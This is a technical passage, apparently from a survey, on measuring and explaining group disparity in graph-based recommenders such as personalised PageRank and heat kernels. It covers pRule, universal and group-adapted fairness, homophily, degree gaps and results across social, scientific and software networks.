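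A less drastic option is to keep the seeds but subtract the part of their score that comes from the restart. At a = 0.85, the restart gives the seeds 0.15 of the total score regardless of the links. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos adjust scores this way for one of the methods they test. With nodes 4, 5 and 6 protected, as in the original example, the adjustment gives a pRule of 40%. A single set of scores can therefore yield 32%, 36% or 40%, so readers need to know which nodes were counted to interpret a published figure.

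An algorithm that corrects the scores to reach parity uses all the nodes, and the parity may hold only for all of them together. Krasanakis and colleagues tested this in 2021 on 12 social, scientific, shopping and software networks. As in their Facebook experiment, they took the seeds from a training set of 10% to 30% of the nodes. They then computed the pRule only on the held-out nodes.

One correction they tried multiplies all protected scores by one constant and all other scores by another, so that the two averages match exactly and the pRule over the whole network is 100%. On the held-out nodes, the pRule averaged 68%, and it reached 80% in only a third of the runs that used plain filters without the sweep ratio. This was better than the uncorrected filters, which averaged 52% and reached 80% in 21% of runs, but still far from parity.

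In the six-node example, nodes 1, 5 and 6 are protected. The correction multiplies their scores by 1.17 and lowers the others by about 13%, which makes the two groups' averages equal. But the seed still holds most of the protected group's score, and the pRule among the other five nodes is only 42%.

The gap depended heavily on the filter. With personalised PageRank at a = 0.99, the correction kept the held-out pRule at 80% or above on 11 of the 12 networks. At a = 0.85 it did so on three, and with a heat kernel at t = 3 on only one. A likely explanation is that very long walks spread most of the score far from the seeds, so training nodes and held-out nodes look alike. Short walks leave the score concentrated around the seeds, so the group totals depend on a few nodes that the recommender will never recommend.

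The sensible default is to compute parity over the nodes eligible for recommendation. In earlier work, Krasanakis and colleagues reported the lower of two parity figures, one for all nodes and one for held-out nodes. They stopped because the held-out figure was almost always the lower one.

### Fair in total, polarised for each user

All the measures so far apply to one set of scores, but a recommender with a million users may produce a million sets, one for each user's seeds. Testing ordinary PageRank, in which every node is a seed, is more convenient than testing every set, but it can give a very misleading answer about the scores produced for individual users.

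Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues studied BOOKS, a network of 92 books about US politics in which two books are linked if customers often bought them together. Left-leaning books make up 47% of the nodes and receive 46% of the PageRank, a pRule of 96%, which would pass almost any test. But when they ran personalised PageRank from each book separately and left out the restart mass, the share of the score that went to left-leaning books was mostly between 0.8 and 1 if the starting book was left-leaning, and mostly between 0 and 0.2 if it was not.

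Even the mildest values in those ranges are severe by the pRule. It is about 22% for a left-leaning seed that gives 0.8 to its own side, and about 28% for a seed on the other side that gives 0.2 to the left.

The aggregate figure did not show this because PageRank with every node as a seed is the average of the personalised scores from each node. If left-leaning seeds give the left about 0.9 and the others give it about 0.1, the two strong biases cancel, and the average is 0.47 × 0.9 + 0.53 × 0.1, or roughly 0.48. Links between the two sides of BOOKS are only about 6% as common as they would be if customers combined books at random, so a walker rarely crosses over.

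In DBLP, a co-authorship network of computer scientists, women are 17% of the authors and receive 16% of the PageRank, and most of the personalised scores are also close to parity. In BOOKS, the total is near parity too, but the personalised scores are polarised, so the aggregate figures alone don't distinguish the two networks.

The six-node example behaves like a mild version of BOOKS. Its two triangles are mirror images, so with every node as a seed the protected group gets exactly half of the score. The individual seeds give it anything from a quarter to three quarters:

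| Seed | Protected share of the score | Protected share without the restart mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.242 | 0.285 |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| 4 | 0.672 | 0.614 |
| 5 or 6 | 0.758 | 0.715 |
| Every node | 0.500 | 0.500 |

### Universal personalised fairness

The BOOKS result led Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues to a stricter criterion, universal personalised fairness, which requires the scores to be fair from every possible seed. They exclude the restart mass, because a walker who keeps jumping back to node i adds 1 − a to the share of i's own group whatever the links are. The protected group should receive the fraction φ of the remaining mass, a.

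Let m_i be the protected group's share of the total score when node i is the only seed, and let s_i be 1 if node i is protected and 0 otherwise. An algorithm is universally φ-fair if, for every node i,

m_i = aφ + (1 − a)s_i.

With φ = 0.5 and a = 0.85, the protected group should receive 0.575 of the total score when the seed is protected and 0.425 when it is not. None of the six nodes comes close to its target share.

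Checking this condition directly would mean running the filter once from every node. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues prove that it is enough to check single hops. Let t_i be the fraction of its value that node i passes to protected nodes at each step, which is the sum of W[u, i] over all u in S. They call an algorithm locally fair if t_i = φ for every node, and prove that an algorithm is universally φ-fair if and only if it is locally fair.

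**If every node passes the share φ of its outgoing score to protected nodes, every seed is fair.** With node i as the only seed, the scores satisfy r = aWr + (1 − a)q, where q is 1 at node i and 0 elsewhere. Summing both sides over the protected nodes gives their total score, m_i, on the left. On the right, each node v contributes a × r[v] × t_v, where t_v is always φ. These contributions total aφ because the scores sum to 1. The restart adds (1 − a)s_i, where s_i is 1 if node i is protected and 0 otherwise. Therefore m_i = aφ + (1 − a)s_i.

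**If every seed is fair, every node passes on the share φ.** Personalised PageRank from node i keeps 1 − a at node i and sends the remaining a along i's links. From then on each neighbour acts as a new seed for the part it receives. This gives

m_i = (1 − a)s_i + a × (sum over u of W[u, i] × m_u).

By assumption, m_i = aφ + (1 − a)s_i and m_u = aφ + (1 − a)s_u for every u. Substitute both. The term (1 − a)s_i appears on each side and drops out, and dividing by a leaves

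φ = aφ + (1 − a)t_i,

because the fractions W[u, i] sum to 1 over all u and to t_i over the protected ones. Subtracting aφ and dividing by 1 − a gives t_i = φ, which completes the proof.

The theorem implies that universal fairness depends only on W, the table of transitions, so nobody can achieve it by adjusting the seeds. Universal fairness also extends to users with several seeds, since their scores are averages of single-seed scores. The first half of the proof does not depend on PageRank. If every node passes the fraction φ to protected nodes, the protected group holds exactly φ of the value after every hop. A heat kernel with column normalisation is therefore also fair from every seed, once one subtracts the value that never left the seed. The argument fails for symmetric normalisation, where the total value changes from hop to hop.

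A filter can satisfy universal fairness, the strictest criterion so far, and still fail the 80% threshold, because universal fairness subtracts the restart mass while the plain score pRule counts it. For example, with two groups of equal size, φ = 0.5 and an unprotected seed, a universally fair filter gives the protected group 0.425 of the total score and the others 0.575, so the pRule is 74%.

### The cost to proximity

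In the six-node example, nodes 1 and 2 have no protected neighbours, and nodes 5 and 6 have no unprotected ones, so reweighting the existing links cannot make these four nodes pass half of their value to each group. Meeting the theorem's condition requires moving value between nodes that are not linked.

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos object mainly that making a filter fair for every possible seed, however biased, drastically changes which nodes count as close and alters the scores more than any single recommendation requires. They also object that some of the modifications artificially lower the seeds' scores to offset the restart mass.

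One can see the effect by making the six nodes locally fair. Suppose each node sends half of its value to each group, splitting it equally among its neighbours there, or among all nodes of the group if it has no neighbours there. With node 1 as the seed, the scores become:

| Node | Original score | Locally fair score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (seed) | 0.306 | 0.252 |
| 2 | 0.201 | 0.129 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.194 |
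| 4 | 0.122 | 0.187 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.060 each | 0.119 each |

Node 4 now outranks node 2, although node 2 is a direct neighbour of the seed and node 4 is two hops away. Nodes 5 and 6, which are three hops away, now score almost as high as node 2. The seed's own score also falls.

This can make the recommendations worse, depending on who belongs to the community. If the hidden members are nodes 2 and 4, as in the earlier AUC example, the locally fair scores have the same AUC as the original ones, 67%. If node 2 is the only hidden member, the AUC falls from 75% to 50%, no better than guessing. The objection is therefore strong where links are good evidence of membership, but weaker where exclusion caused the missing links between groups, because closeness to the seeds then partly measures who had the chance to meet them.

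Krasanakis and Papadopoulos prefer to correct the scores for the seeds in use. This disturbs the network's structure less, but the correction has to be repeated for every new set of seeds, while a locally fair W works for all of them.

Wang, Zhou and Gionis (2026), in *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting*, raise a related objection to local fairness. They consider it too rigid because it can force disproportionate changes to the links or their weights. Parity for the whole of BOOKS requires only one equation to hold, while local fairness requires 92, one for each book. Links between the two sides are so rare that hardly any book is likely to satisfy its own equation.

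### Group-adapted fairness

Wang and colleagues propose a criterion in between. It tests the scores from each group as a whole, without testing them from every node.

Divide the nodes into K groups, and give each group k a target share φ_k, with the targets summing to 1. For each group ℓ, run PageRank with all members of ℓ as equally weighted seeds. Let M_kℓ be the share of the total score that ends up in group k. The group-adapted fairness loss is

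L_g = (1/K²) × (sum over all k and ℓ of (M_kℓ − φ_k)²).

A loss of zero means that every group receives its target share no matter which group the walks start from. The same researchers' plain fairness loss instead uses all nodes as seeds in a single run and averages (share of group k − φ_k)² over the K groups, where φ_k is group k's target share.

They added the extra runs because of homophily, the tendency of nodes to link to others of their own group. In a homophilous network, most of a group's PageRank comes from walks that started inside that group. As in BOOKS, the total can look fair only because walks from each group favor that group and the opposite biases cancel. Starting the walks from one group at a time prevents this.

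In the six-node example, the plain loss is zero when all six nodes are seeds and each group's target is 0.5. The protected group's share is 0.271 when nodes 1, 2 and 3 are the seeds, and 0.729 when nodes 4, 5 and 6 are. Each group's share misses its target by 0.229 in both cases, so the group-adapted loss, which squares this gap, is about 0.053. The group-adapted criterion detects the polarisation with one run of the filter per group instead of one per user, which means two runs instead of six here, and two instead of a million on a two-group network with a million users.

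The definition also extends to more than two groups, and it can measure how far a network is from parity even if exact parity is out of reach. These are advantages over universal fairness, which is all-or-nothing. But the definition has weaknesses, one of which is easy to miss.

Wang and colleagues do not subtract the restart mass. When the walks start in group ℓ, that group receives at least 1 − a of the total score. At the usual setting of a = 0.85, the loss therefore cannot reach zero if any group's target is below 0.15, regardless of the links. Their experiments include targets of 0.1 and 0.9 for two groups, which no set of weights could meet exactly under this criterion.

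For the same reason, group-adapted fairness is not a relaxed form of universal fairness. With two groups and φ = 0.5, a universally fair algorithm gives the protected group 0.575 from protected seeds and 0.425 from unprotected ones, which produces a small group-adapted loss of 0.0056. No algorithm can satisfy both criteria exactly at the same φ, because universal fairness requires the two figures to differ by 1 − a and group-adapted fairness requires them to be equal.

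Worse, a group-adapted loss of zero requires unequal treatment within the groups. Suppose every seed gave the protected group the share φ. A protected seed keeps 1 − a for its own group and passes on a, of which the fraction φ would eventually reach protected nodes. Its share would then be (1 − a) + aφ, which is more than φ and contradicts the supposition. The group averages can therefore equal φ only if some seeds give the protected group more than φ and others give it less, so a user whose personal scores are heavily skewed could belong to a group that looks fair on average. Subtracting the restart mass before comparing shares with targets, as Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues do, would remove the conflict with universal fairness, but averaging over a group could still hide differences among its members.

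Other weaknesses come from how Wang and colleagues pursue the criterion. They change only the weights of existing links, arguing that a platform can promote or demote content from a user's connections more easily than it can create new connections. This preserves the network's structure but limits how far the scores can shift. In the six-node example, even if every node sent all its value towards the other triangle, walks from nodes 1, 2 and 3 would give the protected group only 41%. The links between nodes 1 and 2 and between nodes 5 and 6 would then carry nothing.

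Something similar happened in their illustration with a friendship network of 34 karate club members. They set PageRank targets of 0.1 and 0.9 for two factions that each started with about half. Without limits on how far the weights could move, their method removed many of the links inside the faction whose share had to shrink. With limits, it removed fewer links but ended up further from the targets. The loss is also not convex, so it can have several separate low points, and their algorithm is guaranteed to find one of them but not necessarily the lowest.

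In experiments on five networks, the method that minimises the group-adapted loss achieved the best values of that loss on most of them, but two locally fair methods did better on a Twitter network of 18,470 users. It also didn't clearly avoid the disruption that Wang and colleagues associate with local fairness. On a network of news articles with a target of 0.5, they measured how well each method preserved the original order of articles within each group, using a rank correlation in which 1 means no change. Minimising the plain loss gave 0.97, while minimising the group-adapted loss gave 0.81, close to the 0.80 and 0.81 of the two locally fair methods. On that network, most of the disruption seems to come from requiring parity from each group's point of view, and relaxing the requirement from single nodes to whole groups reduced it very little.

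## Why a neutral filter favours one group

A graph filter applies the same rule to every node, so a gap between two groups' scores must come from its inputs or settings: which nodes are seeds, how links connect the groups, how many links each group has, and how far the filter spreads values. These causes usually act together on real networks, but small examples can separate them.

### Unrepresentative seeds

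In the six-node network, the protected triangle receives 0.242 of the score when node 1 is the only seed and 0.758 when node 6 is the only seed. Using both seeds averages the two sets of scores, which cancels their biases. The protected share is then 0.5 and the pRule is 100%, although the links and the filter have not changed.

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos illustrate this cause with a network of circles and triangles, in which the circles are the protected group. Nodes link mostly to others of the same shape, but the network also has two communities, A and B, and B contains both shapes. The system must find members of B, starting from two known members that are both triangles. It recommends more triangles, including some in A, ahead of the circles in B, which reduces both accuracy and parity. Adding circles to the known members corrects this.

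Nobody has to pick the seeds unfairly for this to happen. If a fraction p of the community is protected and the system knows n members drawn at random, the chance that none of them is protected is about (1 − p)^n:

| Known members | 20% of community protected | 50% of community protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 25% |
| 5 | 33% | 3% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.1% |

In an evenly split community, two random seeds come from the same group half the time. The errors from random draws cancel out over many draws, but each user sees recommendations from only one. Known members are also rarely a random sample. Krasanakis and colleagues suggest that people in one group may be more reluctant to share their information.

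In the Facebook experiments, plain PageRank and heat kernels had pRules of 83% to 92% with dozens of randomly chosen seeds. When protected nodes were excluded from the seeds, both filters had pRules below 80%.

### Homophily and short walks

Homophily makes one-sided seeds more harmful because it keeps walks from quickly leaving the seeds' own group. *Homophily and the Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks*, by Avin, Mathieu and colleagues, tests for homophily by comparing the fraction of links that join the two groups with 2r(1 − r), the fraction expected if people linked at random, where r is the minority's share of the nodes. In the six-node network, one of the seven links (14%) joins the two triangles, compared with an expected 50%.

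How much this matters depends on the length of the walks, and in a simple case one can work out the relationship exactly. Take two groups of equal size, put all the seeds in one of them, and suppose that at each hop every node passes the fraction c of its value to the other group. After n hops the other group holds (1 − (1 − 2c)^n)/2 of the value. Weighting each n by personalised PageRank's (1 − a)a^n and summing gives the other group a share of ac/(1 − a + 2ac). Dividing that by the seed group's share gives

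pRule = Lc / (1 + Lc), where L = a/(1 − a).

L is the mean number of hops before the walk restarts, so Lc is the mean number of times it crosses between the groups. The same calculation for a heat kernel gives the hyperbolic tangent tanh(tc).

| Fraction of value that crosses per hop | PageRank, a = 0.85 | PageRank, a = 0.99 | Heat kernel, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 15% | 75% | 9% |
| 0.14 | 45% | 93% | 40% |
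| 0.50 (no homophily) | 74% | 98% | 91% |

The first row is roughly the situation in BOOKS, the network of political books. At that rate, a walk needs more than 100 hops to make the average of four crossings required for a pRule of 80%. In the last row the links are neutral, and the restart alone limits PageRank at a = 0.85 to a pRule of 74%, as it does for a universally fair filter. The heat kernel leaves less weight at the start, so it does better on neutral networks, but its walks are too short to leave a strongly homophilous group.

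The six-node network doesn't fit the formula exactly, because nodes 1 and 2 have no links to the other triangle and a walk from node 1 takes longer to cross. With node 1 as the seed, the pRule still rises with a, from about 6% at a = 0.5 to 32% at a = 0.85, 63% at a = 0.95 and 90% at a = 0.99.

Homophily is also why these filters work, since they rely on linked nodes being similar. If the target trait and the protected attribute both follow the links, a filter that uses closeness in the graph to find nodes with the trait will also select by the protected attribute.

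### Long walks and degree

In the six-node network, the pRule approaches 100% as a nears 1, but only because the two triangles have the same total degree, 7 each. In general, very long walks give each node a score proportional to its degree.

If each node starts with a value equal to its degree, column normalisation makes it send 1 along each of its links and receive 1 back along each, so the values stay the same after every hop. On a connected network with two-way links, personalised PageRank approaches this pattern as a nears 1, whatever the seeds. In that limit, each node's share of the score is its degree divided by twice the number of links, and the pRule is the lower group's average degree divided by the higher group's.

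Removing the link between nodes 5 and 6 leaves the protected group with a total degree of 5, compared with 7 for the other group. The pRule then approaches 71% as the walks get longer, even if the only seed is a protected node. With symmetric normalisation, the limiting scores are proportional to the square root of degree, so the pRule approaches 82% instead.

When a is close to 1, the walks are long and the scores barely depend on which known members serve as seeds, so the recommender ranks nodes by their number of links. Raising a therefore reduces the bias from one-sided seeds by making the recommendations less personal and more dependent on how many links each node has.

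Degree can produce a large gap without any homophily. Suppose three hubs are all linked to one another, and each has one follower with no other links. The followers are the protected group, so they make up half the nodes and link only to the other group. Even when the followers are the only seeds, with a = 0.85, they receive 34% of the score, a pRule of 51%. This is because each follower passes score only to its hub, while the hub returns only a third of what it passes on.

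### How minorities end up with fewer links

Avin and colleagues built a model of how such degree gaps develop. Nodes join a network one at a time, and each belongs to the minority with probability r. The newcomer picks an existing node with probability proportional to its degree, so popular nodes attract more links. If they belong to the same group, they link. If not, they link with probability ρ, and otherwise the newcomer picks again. At ρ = 1 there is no homophily, and at ρ = 0 the groups are completely separate.

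The rule applies equally to both groups but harms the minority more. In the researchers' example, students choose mentors in a field with few women. Because most applicants are men, a female professor who loses some fraction of the male applicants loses many more students than a male professor who loses the same fraction of the female applicants. The gap then grows because later students prefer mentors who already have many students.

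Avin and colleagues prove that the minority's share of all link ends settles at a fixed value, whatever network the process starts from. Solving their equation for that value gives the ratio of the minority's average degree to the majority's:

| ρ | Minority is 30% of nodes | Minority is 10% of nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no homophily) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 89% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 74% |
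| 0 (complete separation) | 100% | 100% |

Very long walks on such networks would approach these same pRules. The smaller minority does worse, and moderate homophily is more harmful than extreme homophily.

The gap is wider among better-connected nodes. In the model, the number of nodes with degree k falls roughly as k^(−β), where β is above 3 for the minority and below 3 for the majority. In a simulated network of a million nodes with r = 0.3 and ρ = 0.7, the fitted values were 3.07 and 2.86. With these values, the ratio of minority to majority nodes with at least k links is about 62% lower at k = 1,000 than at k = 10. As the network grows, the minority's share of the best-connected nodes tends to zero, which Avin and colleagues call a glass ceiling.

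They also prove that the strong form of this effect requires all three ingredients: a minority, some homophily short of complete separation, and a preference for popular nodes. *Chasm in Hegemony* (2021) narrows the homophily condition for networks that connect members to groups. It finds that a glass ceiling requires homophily in the choices of newcomers who choose by popularity, and that homophily in the choices of newcomers who give every option an equal chance does not create one.

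In a network of computer science mentors and students, Avin and colleagues found the signs their model predicts. Women were 21% of the researchers but under 15% of those with two or more links, and their β was higher than men's (2.91 against 2.58). These findings don't establish the cause, because women leaving research careers early could produce a similar pattern, as Avin and colleagues acknowledge. Their model doesn't include departures.

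In *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018) extended the analysis to heterophily, the tendency to link with the other group. In their model, newcomers weight each candidate's degree by h if the candidate is in their own group and by 1 − h if not, so h = 0.5 is neutral. They simulated networks of 5,000 nodes with a 20% minority. At h = 0 every link joins the two groups, so the minority has half of all link ends. Its share falls to 20% at h = 0.5, drops below that under homophily (h > 0.5), and returns to 20% at h = 1.

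According to the model's equations, minority nodes are least likely to reach high degrees when h is near 0.8. This corresponds to ρ = 0.25 in Avin and colleagues' terms, close to the lowest row in the table above. Karimi and colleagues attribute the dip to competition between the groups, which disappears at h = 1. At moderate homophily, minority nodes attract few newcomers from the majority and also lose some from their own group to the majority's more popular members.

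Complete separation of the two groups therefore restores parity of degree, but it would be the worst case for a personalised filter because a walk starting in one group would never reach the other. As with BOOKS, an aggregate check would not detect this problem.

*Stronger together?* (2024) introduces the term "homophily trap" for cases in which more links within a minority reduce its members' structural opportunities in the network. Advising a minority to build stronger ties among its own members can therefore backfire, though the next set of experiments shows that it doesn't always.

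### What PageRank does with a degree gap

Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues ran PageRank on networks grown by the same kind of rule and measured homophily on the same scale as Karimi and colleagues' h. In one set of networks, both groups had the same homophily. In the other, the unprotected group stayed neutral at 0.5 and only the protected group's homophily varied.

| Protected group | Other group | Every node a seed | One seed at a time |
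|---|---|---|---|
| Homophilous | Homophilous | Near parity, slightly low for the minority | Each group strongly favours itself |
| Heterophilous | Heterophilous | Favours the minority | Favours the minority from either group's seeds |
| Homophilous | Neutral | Favours the protected group | Favours the protected group |
| Heterophilous | Neutral | Favours the other group | Favours the other group |

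The third row is the exception to the homophily trap. If the majority links without regard to group, a minority that links mostly within itself keeps its own score and also receives some from outside. Comparing this with the first row suggests that much of the harm to minorities comes from the majority's preference for its own members. Both kinds of PageRank were fair throughout only when the links were neutral and the groups were the same size.

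The near parity in the first row can coexist with a glass ceiling, because Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues plotted each group's share of the total, while a glass ceiling concerns the top ranks. Shares can also make a gap look small. If a 10% minority has 7% of the link ends, it is only three points below parity, but its average degree is 68% of the majority's.

In *Fairness Rising from the Ranks*, Stoica, Litvak and Chaintreau (2024) simulated Avin and colleagues' model 1,000 times with 1,000 nodes, a 30% minority and six outgoing links per node. A 2023 theory had predicted that PageRank would treat the two groups alike at the very top of the ranking even when their degrees differ. In the simulations, the minority's representation did improve there, but at most other ranks it stayed close to what ranking by degree would give.

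Stoica and colleagues compared PageRank with HITS, a link-ranking algorithm from 1999. HITS gives each node an authority score, the sum of the hub scores of the nodes that link to it, and a hub score, the sum of the authority scores of the nodes it links to. It recalculates both until they settle. At ρ = 0.1, where the rankings by PageRank and degree were close to fair, the minority made up under 20% of the top tenth of the HITS ranking. They also show, using an approximation, that a minority node scores lower in HITS than a majority node with the same number of incoming links, and that the difference grows with homophily.

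HITS can greatly enlarge a degree gap because it effectively walks backwards from a node to its followers and then forwards to whatever else they follow. Popular nodes with the same followers reinforce one another, and homophily makes it likely that they belong to the same group. HITS has no restart to limit long routes and no normalisation to divide a node's value among its links. When Stoica and colleagues added both features, the simulated rankings again roughly matched degree. Restarts and normalisation therefore prevent a filter from greatly enlarging a degree gap, but they do not remove the existing gap.

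The group that benefits need not be the majority. In an Instagram network, men were a slight minority but had the advantage in degree, and HITS enlarged that advantage.

### Popular items in recommendation graphs

In the item networks of collaborative filtering, each hop of a random walk goes from an item to a random user who chose it, and then to a random item in that user's history. An item's popularity corresponds to a node's degree in a social network, so long walks produce scores proportional to popularity.

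In signal processing terms, any list of values on the items is a sum of patterns, and each hop multiplies each pattern by a fixed factor λ, its eigenvalue. The popularity pattern has λ = 1, so hops leave it unchanged, while patterns that separate one taste from another have smaller factors and shrink. Over all hops, personalised PageRank multiplies each pattern by (1 − a)/(1 − aλ), which is 1 for popularity and less than 1 for everything else. A low-pass filter keeps the patterns with λ near 1, so it preserves popularity best.

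Suppose eight people have watched films. One has seen two niche films, N1 and N2. Another has seen both of those and a blockbuster. The other six have seen the blockbuster and one further mainstream film. A new user has watched only N1, so N2 is the obvious suggestion:

| Filter (column normalisation unless stated) | Score of N2 | Score of the blockbuster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one hop | 0.417 | 0.167 |
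| Exactly four hops | 0.268 | 0.290 |
| PageRank, a = 0.5 | 0.183 | 0.104 |
| PageRank, a = 0.85 | 0.217 | 0.254 |
| PageRank, a close to 1 | 0.118 | 0.412 |
| PageRank, a = 0.85, symmetric normalisation | 0.217 | 0.136 |

The pattern that separates niche from mainstream viewers has a factor of about 0.79 here. PageRank keeps 83% of that pattern at a = 0.5 but 46% at a = 0.85, a large enough loss for the blockbuster to overtake N2. In the six-node network, the same increase in a brought the two triangles closer to parity by weakening the bias towards the seeds' group. Here it strengthens the bias towards popular items.

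Symmetric normalisation ranks N2 above the blockbuster again at a = 0.85. But it only delays the effect, because its long-run scores are proportional to the square root of popularity, so the blockbuster eventually overtakes N2 again.

### Which biases the sweep ratio removes

Krasanakis and colleagues divide bias into two types. Stationary bias multiplies a node's score by the same factor whatever the seeds are. Rank-related bias depends on the seeds and comes either from the seeds themselves or from the links around them.

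The sweep ratio exactly removes the first type of bias, which scales a node's score by the same factor whatever the seeds, but it does not remove bias that changes with the seeds. For example, suppose a filter gives node v half its proper score both when the known members are the seeds and when every node is a seed. Dividing one score by the other cancels the half.

In the network of hubs and followers, most of the gap comes from degree. With the three hubs as seeds, using sweep ratios instead of plain scores raises the pRule from 28% to 73%. In the original six-node network, the two triangles have equal degree, so there is no constant disadvantage for the ratio to correct, and the pRule goes from 32% to 30%.

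On the two Facebook networks with random seeds, the sweep ratio changed the pRule by at most three points, and in one case lowered it. On a Twitter network of political retweets, where all the seeds came from one side, the ratio made the researchers' own correction less effective, so it is a poor remedy for one-sided seeds. They took this result as a sign that the filters might have no stationary bias there, or that the earlier gains came from better ranking quality.

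Bias that depends on the seeds is also harder to undo by changing the seeds. Krasanakis and colleagues derive a bound on how much the priors must change to produce a given change in the scores. For PageRank with symmetric normalisation and a = 0.85, the change in the priors can be up to 12 times as large as the change in the scores, because the filter smooths away much of its input.

### Whether to blame the graph or the seeds

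Krasanakis and Papadopoulos argue that suitable priors can mitigate any structural bias in a connected graph. They conclude that an unfair result can be blamed on the priors as well as on the graph's structure, since the large priors are too far from the protected group. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues attribute the problem to the links, because only changing the transitions can make PageRank fair from every seed.

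Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues identified a limit to how far the choice of seeds can explain the disparity. Scores from several seeds are averages of the scores from each one, so some choice of seeds can give the protected group a share φ only if at least one node, as the sole seed, gives it φ or more and at least one gives it φ or less. The network of hubs and followers fails this condition for φ = 0.5 because its followers get at most 34% of the score, whichever seeds are used. Even with symmetric normalisation, which Krasanakis and Papadopoulos favour, the pRule cannot exceed 88% in this network. Closing the rest of the gap would require negative priors, which cannot be interpreted as marking known members.

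Suitable priors, where they exist, show only that priors can compensate for the links. An edited prior may also give weight to nodes that are not known to be members of the community, so it corrects the result more than it improves the record of the community.

In *Link Recommendations for PageRank Fairness*, Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues (2022) prove when adding a link to the graph raises the protected group's share of PageRank. A new link from node x to node y does so if and only if PageRank seeded at y gives that group a larger share than PageRank seeded at x's current neighbours does on average. The effect is largest when x has a high PageRank and few links.

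In the six-node network, node 1's neighbours give the protected group 0.285 on average and node 6 gives it 0.758, so a link from node 1 to node 6 qualifies. Adding the link as a two-way friendship raises the pRule from 32% to 60% with node 1 as the seed, and to 46% with node 2 as the seed. Making node 6 a second seed achieved full parity, but only for that one set of recommendations. The friendship achieves less for node 1 but also helps every other user.

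A one-way link, by contrast, can strengthen one group's preference for itself. If node 1 follows node 6 but not the reverse, the protected group's share from node 1 rises from 0.242 to 0.464, and its share from node 6 rises from 0.758 to 0.801. It has been proved that any link that raises the group's share from one seed also raises it from every seed with a path to the link's source, so such a link cannot reduce both groups' preference for themselves.

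The cause of the gap depends on what the seeds represent. If they are a small sample of a community that contains both groups, a one-sided selection is a sampling error, and the natural remedy is to find more members. If they are one person's full viewing history or list of friends, there is no error to correct, and the gap reflects who is linked to whom.

Two extra runs of the filter help to tell the causes apart. The first uses every node as a seed, so any remaining gap comes from the network. The pRule is then 100% in the six-node network and 39% in the network of hubs and followers. The second run takes its seeds from the other group. In the six-node network the gap reverses, which points to homophily and one-sided seeds. In the network of hubs and followers, the followers still score lower, whichever group supplies the seeds.

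## How large the disparity is on social, scientific and software networks

The published measurements vary more with the choice of seeds than with the kind of network. Most pRules are above 80% when every node is a seed, but most are below 80% when the seeds all come from one community. In the single-community case, one group's average score on a network of Amazon products is about 1% of the other's.

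### The design of the twelve-network experiment

The broadest test is the 2021 experiment by Krasanakis and colleagues on three social networks, four scientific networks, four software networks and one product network. On each network they ran personalised PageRank at a = 0.85 and a = 0.99 and heat kernels at two values of t, each with and without the sweep ratio, for a total of eight filters. All eight used symmetric normalisation and treated links as two-way.

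The target community was usually the first community in the data with more than 100 nodes. If the data had no sensitive attribute such as gender, the next community with more than 100 nodes became the protected group. The seeds were the target community's members in a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the nodes. The reported AUC and pRule values were computed only on the held-out nodes and are averaged over the three fractions.

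| Network | Node | Link | Target community | Protected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (two networks) | User | Friendship | Users with an anonymised education attribute | Users with one value of an anonymised gender attribute |
| Twitter | User | Retweet | One political side | The other side |
| ACM, DBLP | Author | Joint paper | Authors published in one venue | Authors published in another venue |
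| Citeseer | Paper | Citation | One research topic | Another topic |
| PubMed | Paper on diabetes | Citation | One type of diabetes | Another type |
| Amazon | Product | Frequent joint purchase | One product category | Another category |
| Ant, Log4J, Squirrel | Java method | Call from one method to another | Methods of one class | Methods of another class |
| Maven | Java library | Dependency | Libraries of one project | Libraries of another project |

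Among the software networks, Ant, Log4J and Squirrel are Java programs. A method in Java is a named block of code, and a class groups related methods. Finding the members of a class means working out from the calls between methods which ones belong together. Maven Central is a public store of Java libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. A link there means one library depends on the other. Some projects, such as Selenium, publish several libraries.

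Krasanakis and colleagues give reasons for protecting such groups. A developer looking for code related to a planned change may not want the search to skip a subsystem that is pivotal to the program. Someone searching the medical literature may need a less-known type of diabetes to have a fair chance of appearing in the results.

### Results for personalised PageRank

| Type | Network | Nodes | Protected | AUC, a = 0.85 | pRule, a = 0.85 | AUC, a = 0.99 | pRule, a = 0.99 |
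|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Facebook, larger | 333 | 36% | 57% | 91% | 56% | 93% |
| Social | Facebook, smaller | 170 | 46% | 52% | 94% | 51% | 98% |
| Social | Twitter | 18,470 | 39% | 97% | 13% | 74% | 69% |
| Scientific | ACM | 505,016 | 0.2% | 71% | 48% | 70% | 53% |
| Scientific | DBLP | 978,488 | 0.02% | 92% | 75% | 92% | 66% |
| Scientific | Citeseer | 3,327 | 20% | 84% | 13% | 84% | 40% |
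| Scientific | PubMed | 19,717 | 39% | 90% | 45% | 79% | 75% |
| Software | Ant | 4,920 | 7% | 78% | 59% | 71% | 92% |
| Software | Log4J | 2,121 | 13% | 78% | 77% | 74% | 94% |
| Software | Squirrel | 6,791 | 5% | 64% | 36% | 63% | 46% |
| Software | Maven | 76,137 | 0.6% | 100% | 50% | 98% | 77% |
| Products | Amazon | 554,789 | 12% | 81% | 1% | 83% | 1% |

These results do not use the sweep ratio. At a = 0.85, only the two Facebook networks reach a pRule of 80%, and the filter predicts worst on those two. Random scores would have a pRule near 100% on a large network, so a high pRule with an AUC of 52% is little evidence of how the filter behaves when it predicts well. A poor AUC does not guarantee parity, since Squirrel has an AUC of 64% and a pRule of only 36%.

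The type of network only weakly predicts how large the disparity is. At a = 0.85, the pRule ranges from 13% to 94% on the social networks, from 13% to 75% on the scientific networks and from 36% to 77% on the software networks.

The four filters without the sweep ratio averaged 52% and reached 80% in 10 of 48 combinations of network and filter. Eight of the ten were on the two Facebook networks, and the other two were on Ant and Log4J at a = 0.99. Without the Facebook networks, the average falls to 44% and only 2 of 40 combinations reach 80%.

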